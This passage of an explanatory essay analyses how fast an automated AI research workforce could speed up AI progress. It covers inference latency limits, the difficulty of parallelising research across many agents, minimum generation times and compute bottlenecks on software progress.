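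Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the best run further. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text from the company's codebase about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Larger models may explain part of that speedup, so the formula can't use the sevenfold figure directly. If automated research made algorithms improve ten times as fast as Epoch AI's estimate, the best length would fall from 8.6 months to about a month, assuming that developers couldn't apply the improvements partway through a run. Ordinary H100 links would still allow an efficient run of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, at least 20 times what Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

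## How fast can a single AI system think?

A trained model's effect on a takeoff depends partly on how quickly it can work through a problem. Nick Bostrom and others have argued that machines could think thousands or millions of times faster than people. In 2026, leading models on ordinary GPUs write roughly 10 to 25 times as fast as a person talks. On hardware built for speed, they write a few hundred times as fast.

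### Neurons and transistors

One argument that an AI could think faster than a human compares the components of computers and brains. Bostrom, quoted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, says that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor takes about 2 billion steps, ten million times as many. *Superintelligence 5*, one of the reading-group notes on his book, adds that electronic components could communicate about two million times faster than neurons.

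Bostrom uses the term speed superintelligence for a mind that can do what a human mind does, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as the brain would. In a passage in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running at 10,000 times the brain's speed writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the brain's speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

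In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI could think 10,000 times faster than humans even if a computer needed 1,000 transistor operations to match a single firing of a neuron. They add that they aren't predicting how many operations it would really take.

The speed of thought depends less on the total number of operations than on how many have to happen in sequence. If neurons fire 200 times a second, anything a person does in half a second takes at most about 100 firings in sequence, though billions of neurons work at the same time. A language model needs a much longer sequence because it writes one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer. In each layer, the chips fetch parameters from memory, multiply, and exchange partial results before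 the next layer can start. On current GPUs, this takes millions of clock cycles per token.

### How long one token takes

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and stores each one in 8 bits. The hardware then has to read 100 gigabytes from memory to write a token. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so one chip of that speed with enough memory for the model would take about 30 milliseconds per token, or about 33 tokens a second. Splitting the parameters evenly across 64 such chips would cut the reading time to less than half a millisecond, which would allow about 2,100 tokens a second.

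But the chips also have to combine their results. With 100 layers, two exchanges per layer and 10 microseconds per exchange, this adds 2 milliseconds. The total is about 2.5 milliseconds per token, or 400 tokens a second. A 2-gigahertz chip goes through about 5 million clock cycles in the time the model takes to write one token.

| Change to the 64-chip system | Reading time | Exchange time | Tokens per second |
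|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 ms | 2 ms | 400 |
| Twice as many chips | 0.23 ms | 2 ms | 450 |
| Memory as fast as Rubin's | 0.08 ms | 2 ms | 480 |
| Unlimited memory bandwidth | 0 | 2 ms | 500 |
| Exchanges that take half as long | 0.47 ms | 1 ms | 680 |

This example assumes that an exchange takes equally long however many chips join in. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, drops that assumption. If N chips split each matrix along both of its sides, about √N of them take part in each exchange, and they pass data around a ring one message at a time:

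time per token = M / (N × B) + 4 × L × t × 2 × (√N − 1)

Here M is the size of the parameters in bytes, B the memory bandwidth of one chip, L the number of layers and t the time for one message, about a microsecond. The 4 is the number of exchanges per layer. Adding chips reduces the first term but increases the second, so beyond a certain number it makes the model slower. The 100-billion-parameter model would run fastest on about 18 H100s, writing about 235 tokens a second. Larger systems can exchange data in a tree, which takes fewer steps than a ring.

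This top speed has risen slowly. Using a more detailed version of the formula, Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, could write at most 105 tokens a second on V100s, 132 on A100s and 152 on H100s. The limit rose 45% over two generations of chips, while their 16-bit arithmetic became about eight times as fast.

In tests, newer chips also run well below the speed their memory bandwidth would allow. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, tested a server with eight B200s on GLM-5, an open Chinese model that uses roughly 40 billion parameters per token. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, the server could generate about 1,500 tokens a second with 8-bit parameters. The best result with conventional software was 136. TileRT, a program that runs continuously on the GPUs instead of launching thousands of small programs one after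 another, reached 494. However, it had to be written separately for each model design and served only one user at a time.

### How current systems compare with people

People speak English at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240. A token is roughly three-quarters of a word, so these rates are about 3.3 tokens a second for speaking and 5 for reading.

In *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) measured about 40 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in its standard mode, or 12 times the speed of speech. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78 tokens a second for the largest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or 24 times the speed of speech.

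The fastest services use chips that keep the whole model in on-chip memory. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on Cerebras wafers at up to 750 tokens a second, about 230 times the speed of speech and up to 14 times the model's standard speed. Cerebras has also run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens a second, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*.

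NVIDIA reports that its Groq 3 system generates 3,431 tokens a second, about 1,000 times the speed of speech, but this figure is for Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that the result came from a private test system, while the competing results came from public services with customers.

Models have a larger advantage in reading, because they can process all the tokens of a document at once. A person would need more than five hours to read 100,000 tokens. For the 100-billion-parameter model, 64 H100s could do the arithmetic in less than a second.

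Speech is a rough measure of thought. A person speaking for eight hours would produce about 95,000 tokens, so the comparison is accurate only if a model needs about that many tokens to do a day's work. If it needs a million, because it reasons at length about things a person sees immediately, GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage falls from 230 times to about 20. If it needs 10,000, the advantage rises to more than 2,000.

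### Drafts, smaller models and on-chip memory

Speculative decoding lets a large model write several tokens in one pass. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, much as it would process a passage of text during training. It accepts each drafted token with a probability that depends on how likely each model rated that token. At the first rejection, the large model supplies its own token and discards the rest of the draft. The acceptance rule ensures that the text has exactly the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone.

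If the large model accepts each token with probability α, a draft of γ tokens yields on average:

tokens per pass = (1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)

Erdil found acceptance rates of 70% to 90%. At 80%, a five-token draft yields 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model, and even an endless draft would yield only 5. Drafting also takes time. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, drafting five tokens adds half a pass, and the net speedup is about 2.2-fold. The speedup is probably smaller on harder text, because the small model is less likely to guess the next step of a difficult argument.

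Smaller models are faster too. Erdil estimates that speed falls with the square root of a model's size, so a model with a quarter of the parameters writes about twice as fast. Google's PaLM models fit this rule closely, taking 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*. The extra speed only helps with problems the smaller model can solve.

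On-chip memory nearly eliminates the time spent reading parameters, but other delays remain. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) describes how Cerebras would spread Kimi K3, which has 3 trillion parameters, over 59 wafers. Each wafer holds one or two layers and passes its results to the next in about 2 microseconds, which adds up to about 0.12 milliseconds per token. Reading all 1.5 terabytes of parameters would take another 0.07 milliseconds at the WSE-3's bandwidth. At 2,000 tokens a second, in the upper part of the range Cerebras gives, each token takes 0.5 milliseconds. Most of that time is presumably spent on the chain of calculations inside the layers.

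This helps explain why a large increase in memory bandwidth brings a much smaller increase in speed. Cerebras's next system, the CS-4, has about 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, but the company claims at most a 30-fold gain in speed over GPUs. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) forecasts that it will write nearly 4,000 tokens a second with frontier models. The paper gives a figure of 2,000 for the current system, well above the 750 that OpenAI offers, so the forecast may be optimistic.

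The CS-4 runs the same silicon as its predecessor at twice the clock speed, and each wafer draws almost twice the power. Its memory stays at 44 gigabytes. Newer manufacturing processes have almost stopped shrinking SRAM cells, so future wafers can't easily hold much more of a model, and spreading a model over more wafers adds hops between them.

### What larger speed-ups would require

Bostrom's figures can be turned into a time limit for each layer. The table assumes a 100-layer model that writes one token per pass.

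| Speed relative to speech | Tokens per second | Time per token | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 330 | 3 ms | 30 microseconds |
| 1,000× | 3,300 | 0.3 ms | 3 microseconds |
| 10,000× | 33,000 | 30 microseconds | 0.3 microseconds |
| 1,000,000× | 3.3 million | 0.3 microseconds | 3 nanoseconds |

At 10,000 times the speed of speech, each layer must finish in less time than it takes to send one message between chips today. At a million times, each layer must finish in about six ticks of a 2-gigahertz clock, but adding up 12,000 products in pairs alone takes 14 steps. Speculative decoding would relax these limits by a small factor, and a shallower model would relax them further, but a million-fold speed-up would still require a very different kind of model or much faster circuits.

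A comment under the LessWrong post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* proposes an extreme design in which every parameter has its own multiplier. The commenter estimates that this would run a model one to two million times faster than the brain, but would need about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100 for 175 billion parameters. Each token would still have to pass through the layers in order. If the model had 96 layers like GPT-3, with four multiplications per layer and about 15 clock ticks for each multiplication, a token would take nearly 6,000 ticks. One user would then get at most about 300,000 tokens a second, or 90,000 times the speed of speech, and the time signals need to cross that much silicon would reduce this further.

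A brain emulation would face delays similar to those of a language model generating tokens. Neurons can affect one another within about a millisecond. If the emulation's chips had to exchange signals once per simulated millisecond, and each exchange took a microsecond, the emulation could run at most 1,000 times as fast as a brain.

### Fewer copies at higher speed

Running an AI system faster lowers the total output of each GPU, because GPUs are most efficient when they serve many users together. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues tested, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. With about 30 times less output and each user receiving tokens about 10 times as fast, the same GPUs can run only about one three-hundredth as many copies of the model.

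Erdil explains that without latency, eight times as many chips could run a model four times as fast at only twice the cost per token, and developers could repeat this indefinitely. In practice, communication between chips soon takes up most of the time.

Customers pay extra for speed. According to Xie, Nanos and Kan, Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that was at first 2.5 times as fast as the normal mode and later less than twice as fast.

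Long tasks worsen this trade-off because, for every new token, the model has to read a cache of intermediate results for all the text it has processed. Users can share the parameters, but each usually needs a separate cache. Erdil calculates that for Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 36 gigabytes. With more than about seven users at that length, the chips spend longer reading caches than parameters.

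On Cerebras wafers, the cache also takes up scarce on-chip memory. Xie, Shan and Chu estimate that serving 256 long requests at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro would take about 40 wafers, more than $20 million of equipment and a megawatt of power. That comes to about $80,000 of equipment and 4 kilowatts per request.

Engineers are making it cheaper to generate tokens quickly. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports that Cerebras now uses GPUs to process prompts and reserves its wafers for generating output. In the company's own production test with a 120-billion-parameter model, this produced five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed. A developer could also run most copies of an AI system slowly and use fast hardware only for tasks that are holding up the others.

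### What faster thinking shortens

Faster token generation shortens only the part of a task spent generating tokens. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) describes a Cerebras test on GDPval, a set of professional tasks such as preparing legal briefs and financial models. OpenAI's fast mode completed the tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard mode, although it generates tokens up to 14 times as fast. If the full 14-fold gain applied throughout, Amdahl's law implies that generating tokens took about 88% of the original time. In that case, even instant token generation would have sped up the tasks by a factor of less than nine.

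At current speeds, a model running on ordinary GPUs can probably do the reading, reasoning and coding parts of research about ten times as fast as a human researcher. On the fastest hardware, it may be a few hundred times as fast. A model can also work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as a person with a 40-hour job. These estimates apply only where the model can do the work as well as the researcher and doesn't need far more tokens to do it.

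Faster thinking speeds up only part of a research project, because experiments also take time to run. OpenAI says that its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and that its fast mode is moving them toward several rounds a day. The model can plan the experiments, write the code and summarise the results sooner, but this doesn't shorten an eight-hour training run. Laboratory work, deliveries and decisions that need a person's approval don't speed up either. If a project needs 40 hours of thinking and 40 hours of experiments, thinking 200 times faster cuts the thinking to 12 minutes, but the whole project finishes only about twice as fast.

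## Can more AI researchers always speed up research?

A developer that wants faster research can make each AI researcher think faster, or it can run more of them at once. Early mathematical models of a takeoff treated a thousand researchers at normal speed as equivalent to one researcher working a thousand times as fast. Since the mid-2000s, hardware has mostly provided more processors, not faster ones. How much research can speed up therefore depends heavily on how well AI researchers can divide up their work.

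### Solomonoff's series

Suppose AI systems take over all the work of making computers faster. Each time computers double in speed, the AI researchers running on them also think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), so after four years computers would have doubled in speed infinitely many times and become infinitely fast, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

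This is Ord's simplified version of a model that Solomonoff set out in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The original equations used the number of AI researchers instead of their speed. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once AI had doubled that number, the cost would halve in two years, which would make still more AI researchers affordable.

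In this version the workforce becomes infinite after a delay that depends on spending. The delay would be about four and a half years if a year's budget could at first buy AI equivalent to the whole human computer science community. It would be 11 years with a tenth of that budget and about 21 years with a hundredth.

Solomonoff took the infinite workforce as a sign that the equations would stop working at some point, probably because computing costs couldn't keep falling exponentially. But he thought the workforce would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. He compared the result to presenting a century of inventions, from relativity to the digital computer, in a single year. That comparison assumes a hundred times as many researchers would make discoveries a hundred times as fast.

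The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how strong the feedback between knowledge and computing power has to be to cause a singularity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), computers produce knowledge at a rate that depends on their total power, and the knowledge leads to better computers. If total power grows in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. But if knowledge increases both the speed of each computer and the number of computers, total power grows as the square of knowledge, and the model produces a singularity.

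Growth only slightly faster than exponential can reach infinity in a finite time. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) models a quantity whose growth rate equals its size raised to an exponent. With an exponent of 2, the quantity reaches infinity after 1 unit of time, and with 1.01, it takes 100 units. With an exponent of exactly 1, growth is exponential and the quantity never reaches infinity.

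In Moravec's 1999 example, the growing number of computers turns exponential growth into a singularity. This works only if adding computers contributes as much as an equal increase in their speed. If the extra computers mostly repeated one another's work, growth would be exponential again.

The simplified version of Solomonoff's model avoids this problem because each researcher gets faster. But hardware has increased total output much more than it has increased the speed of a single AI system.

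### Dividing research among millions of workers

Automation could greatly expand the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate 10¹³ tokens a day. They assume that a researcher produces about 500,000 tokens a day, which is how many models used in one benchmark on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, though they consider anything from 2 million to 200 million plausible. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI researchers would cost no more to run than today's models.

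Economists' standard models already allow for some wasted effort by making the pace of progress proportional to the number of researchers raised to an exponent, λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.4 in their projection, based on Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. At that value, a workforce a thousand times larger would speed up progress about 16,000-fold, which is hard to believe. With any λ above zero, enough researchers could achieve any pace.

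Chan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Economists have checked these models against growth rates of a few percent a year. The models imply that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in a finite time, but people have to solve some problems in sequence, and hardware can run only so fast.

The economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI proposes a different model in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026). A second factory can double the output of goods, but a second research team adds nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first. More researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers would double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements,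 probably several times over.

Trammell calls the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining work "parallelization technology". Examples include simulators that let engineers test many changes at once and software for coordinating AI agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own). In his model, the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. If existing tools let only 10,000 researchers work together productively, a million more would add nothing until the tools improved.

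Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than parallelization technology, which would explain why standard models have fitted the past reasonably well. Automation could reverse this by making researchers plentiful. The pace of research would then depend on how quickly parallelization technology improves.

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Effect of automating research |
|---|---|
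| At least as fast as growth in the research workforce | The same explosion as in the standard model |
| Slower than the workforce, but faster than technology in general | An explosion, but a slower one |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Possibly a higher growth rate, but no continuing acceleration |

These cases assume that the standard model would predict an explosion in the first place, which depends on the returns to research effort.

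Trammell identifies two sources of delay in AI research, experiments and coordination. Extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't make a long one finish much sooner. Coordination takes time because a million researchers need a million plans that don't overlap, and they have to learn from one another's results, move to the most promising projects and fit their discoveries together.

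AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything an existing copy knows, and copies can exchange code and experiment records without years of training. They also presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together, but he doesn't think that number will be unlimited.

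Copies of one model also tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

Solomonoff was more optimistic. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that a machine with n times a person's capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share every detail of their thinking. Human scientists can share only what they put into words. Most AI agents today also communicate in text, so they get little of this benefit. A single machine of this kind would need fast links between its chips, and those links already limit large training runs.

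Another reason Chan and colleagues give for expecting large speed-ups is that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers. This is good evidence that researchers are scarce now, but it doesn't show how much the ten-millionth researcher would add. Their argument about researcher quality is a stronger answer to Trammell. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, so AI systems could speed up research by becoming smarter, even if their number didn't grow. Trammell agrees that this would help.

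To find out how many agents can usefully work on a research problem at once, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups the same problem and the same amount of time. They might try to train NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly that size can rise.

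### Results from teams of agents

Several groups ran related tests in 2026. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) tested agents on 30 past machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle. Each agent had its own GPU, and all of them drew on a shared pool of solutions. Their score was the average percentage of human entries they beat.

| Number of agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
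|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 57% | 64% |
| 4 | 57% | 71% | 77% |
| 8 | 60% | 72% | 76% |

Four agents did as well in 3 hours as one did in 24. Going from four agents to eight made almost no difference, and the small changes are within the margin of error. The results fit this formula closely, where N is the number of agents, t is the time in hours and the logarithms are to base 10:

score = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

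According to the formula, about six agents could do one agent's 24 hours of work in 3 hours. Doing eight agents' 24 hours of work in 3 hours would take about 230 agents, or 29 times as many for an eightfold speed-up. The figure of 230 is extrapolated far beyond the test, which used at most eight agents. The formula may also overstate how much extra agents help, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose one in which enough agents can reach a perfect score in any amount of time, however short. Trammell's objection to standard growth models applies to this formula too.

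Software engineering seems to divide better, at least with much larger teams. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents six hours to recreate five large programs from scratch. The agents had no manager. They chose their own tasks, announced what they were working on and merged their code into a shared project. On average, programs built by one agent passed 19% of the tests, while those built by 8, 32 and 128 agents passed 21%, 27% and 29%.

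Zhan and colleagues also tried 1,024 agents on one of the programs, the document converter pandoc. One agent passed 34% of the tests, 128 passed 51% and 1,024 passed 55%. Larger teams also got results sooner. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests at the half-hour check, while 8 agents took an hour and a half, so sixteen times as many agents needed roughly a third of the time.

The small gains from extra agents probably reflect real difficulty in dividing the work. Gains on tests like these must shrink as scores approach 100%, but most of the Agensh scores were far below that.

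Adding agents can even make a team perform worse. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on 12 automatically scored tasks, including writing fast GPU programs and formalising mathematical proofs. On all four tasks where very large teams were tested, the score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Putting one agent in charge of assigning the work also lowered scores.

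Running agents independently and keeping the best result avoids coordination problems, but each added agent soon helps less. In the same tests, 50 independent agents achieved at least 81% of the improvement that 100 did. Wang and colleagues explain this with a statistical model. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above a typical attempt. Doubling that lead takes about two million attempts, which is the size of the smallest workforce in Chan and colleagues' range.

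Small teams did better because sharing discoveries raised the typical score, while separate teams still explored different approaches. Across the 12 tasks, ten teams of ten agents scored 27% higher on average than 100 independent agents. Giving a lone agent more time wasn't a good substitute for teamwork. On one machine-learning task, doubling a lone agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents sharing their work for 6 hours gained more than 5 points.

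The test closest to Trammell's NanoGPT proposal used only four agents. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, asked agents to improve the training program for a similar small model, nanochat. Four independent agents splitting a budget got the same average result as one agent with the whole budget. On three other tasks, four agents did better than one on the same budget. Even on nanochat, four agents running side by side would presumably spend the budget in about a quarter of the time, and so reach the same result sooner.

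Tan and colleagues also found that as agents' records of past attempts grew, the agents made smaller changes and reasoned less about each one. Clearing every agent's memory and restarting the whole team from its best solution restarted progress. On a programming contest problem, a stalled team that was reset this way gained 9.2%, compared with 1.4% for one that carried on as before, and cost little more than half as much. With this method, four communicating agents also beat a single agent on nanochat.

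Other tests give mixed evidence on whether copies of a model produce ideas that are too similar. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents working on nanochat formed three teams to work on the model's design, training schedule and optimizer. Their first improvement was one that a single agent had never proposed in 100 attempts. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents post-trained a 4-billion-parameter model in 104 hours and slightly outscored the version its developer had released. But they settled early on one recipe and mostly recombined known methods.

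Physical experiments can run in parallel too, if a developer buys enough equipment. *ENPIRE* (2026) paired each agent with its own robot, and adding more pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable way to control the robots.

So far, adding agents has sped up work, but usually by much less than the increase in their number. Dividing agents into small teams and clearing their memories got more out of the same model without new hardware, so parallelization technology is improving. Nobody has measured whether it can improve as fast as an automated workforce would grow. The largest team in these experiments had 1,024 agents, about a two-thousandth of the smallest workforce Chan and colleagues expect.

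### A minimum time for each generation

Even a perfectly coordinated workforce may be unable to make each improvement arbitrarily quickly. Ord's model follows AI progress one generation at a time. Each cycle of the feedback loop improves AI's abilities by some amount and takes some time, and both can change from one cycle to the next. Many economic models leave out this delay and treat improvement as continuous.

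Ord proves that abilities reach infinity in a finite time if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- All the generation times, added together, come to a finite total.
- All the gains, added together, grow without limit.

Both conditions are necessary. If each generation takes at least some fixed time, only a limited number can finish by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total by then is finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, abilities never pass that total, even after infinitely many generations.

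Shrinking generation times don't always add up to a finite total. Suppose the first generation takes two years, and the nth generation of researchers works n times as fast as the first. The times are 2, 1, ⅔, ½ years and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If the nth generation instead works n² times as fast, the sum is only about 3.3 years. When each generation is faster than the last by a constant percentage, the sum is finite. Even a 10% gain per generation gives a total of 22 years.

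The result therefore depends less on how large each speed-up is than on whether the speed-ups can continue forever, which Ord doubts. Suppose no generation in Solomonoff's series can take less than three months, about as long as some large training runs. The first four doublings still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, but every later doubling also takes 3 months.

| Doublings completed | With no minimum | With a three-month minimum |
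|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 5 | 3.88 years | 4 years |
| 10 | A day and a half before the end of year 4 | 5.25 years |
| 20 | Two minutes before the end of year 4 | 7.75 years |
| 30 | A tenth of a second before the end of year 4 | 10.25 years |

After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, not infinitely fast. From then on, their speed doubles four times a year, so it grows exponentially at a constant rate of 16-fold per year.

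Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might follow a similar path. AI first improves exponentially, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over their work, generation times fall and growth speeds up. Once generation times can't fall any further, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Finally, growth slows as AI approaches some upper limit.

A minimum generation time rules out a singularity, but it still allows extremely fast growth. Forethought roughly estimates that better software could increase effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude. At 16-fold a year, that would take about ten years, or less if the minimum were shorter or the gain from each generation kept growing. Growth can keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. For example, if some measure of ability starts at 2 and each three-month generation squares it, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after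 a year.

Progress could also become dangerously fast without continuing to accelerate. Ord points out that if automation made AI research ten times as fast and then had no further effect, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

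## Can better software outrun a fixed stock of chips?

An automated research workforce would have to share its chips with its own experiments. Automated researchers need only some inference to think up a new training method, but they have to train models to learn whether it works. Experiments already take up most of the compute in AI research. In 2024 they used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute, and the final training of released models used 10%, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

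Some people doubt that a software intelligence explosion is possible, mainly because a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run. Once experiments fill every chip, extra researchers can only choose and design the experiments better, and eventually little is left to improve. Meanwhile the easy discoveries run out, so each new gain takes more experiments than the last. Progress would then slow however many researchers there were.

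### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can replace another. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, applied it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

pace = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for research and L is the amount of research labour, human or automated. Both start at 1, as does the pace of software progress. The weight α reflects how much of the work depends on compute, and ρ reflects how easily labour can replace compute.

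If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. With K fixed at 1, the pace therefore cannot exceed α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ at −0.2, this ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could not make software improve more than 32 times as fast as today.

Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity below 1 means a shortage of one input eventually limits output. The table gives the pace of progress relative to today, calculated with equal weights and fixed compute.

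| ρ | Elasticity σ | 1,000 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18× | 109× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 32× | 1,000× | no limit |

Published estimates of ρ for labour and physical capital range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100. Epoch AI used an estimate of −0.4 from American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

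Even a ceiling of 32 would allow a year's worth of today's improvements in about 11 days. The objection is much stronger if ρ is −0.4 or lower, or if discoveries soon become so hard to find that even 32 times the research effort can't sustain progress.

### What clever researchers could do with the same chips

Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. Economists have mostly estimated ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best instead of the median.

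That is a guess by eight people, but it suggests that better judgement gets more out of the same experiments. If the formula is right, though, better judgement counts as extra labour, and no amount of labour removes the ceiling.

Davidson also argues that the ceiling is higher than the economic estimates imply. Estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that companies with plenty of one input eventually invent ways of working that make good use of it. Davidson thinks automated researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. But they would have to find out which new ways of working are best, and that might take experiments too.

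Researchers with plenty of time could save compute by catching mistakes before an experiment starts, stopping it as soon as the answer is clear, and testing ideas on smaller models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Researchers could also concentrate on improvements that need little compute, such as better prompts and better software around a model. For an explosion to continue, only one of these approaches has to keep working.

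Davidson also can't believe that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up progress less than tenfold, and he has some doubts about any ceiling below thirtyfold, so he expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0. This amounts to choosing ρ to fit an intuition about the result, and he accepts that a sceptic could have the opposite intuition.

The most important disagreement is over whether better algorithms let a company run more useful experiments on the same chips. Suppose a company has enough research compute for ten experiments, each a tenth the size of its largest training run. Its algorithms then become twice as efficient. If the company can learn what it needs from models as capable as the old experimental ones, it can now run twenty experiments. Labour and experiments have both doubled, so the fixed stock of chips no longer fixes either one. But if a useful experiment has to stay at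 a tenth of the size of the largest run, the company can still run only ten, although the experimental models and the large model they inform are both better than before.

Davidson thinks history favours the first possibility. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell, yet algorithms kept improving. However, Forethought's own report on automated research suggests that they kept improving because larger computers let researchers look for algorithms at scales nobody had tried before, where easy discoveries remained. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would stop gaining access to new scales.

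After allowing for compute bottlenecks, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. By "explosion" he meant effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. He expected that a bottleneck would probably matter little at first but become very important later. The table partly supports this. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is three times slower at a ρ of −0.2 than at a ρ of zero, and with a million times the labour it is more than 40 times slower.

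### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Not every company existed for the whole period, so they had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

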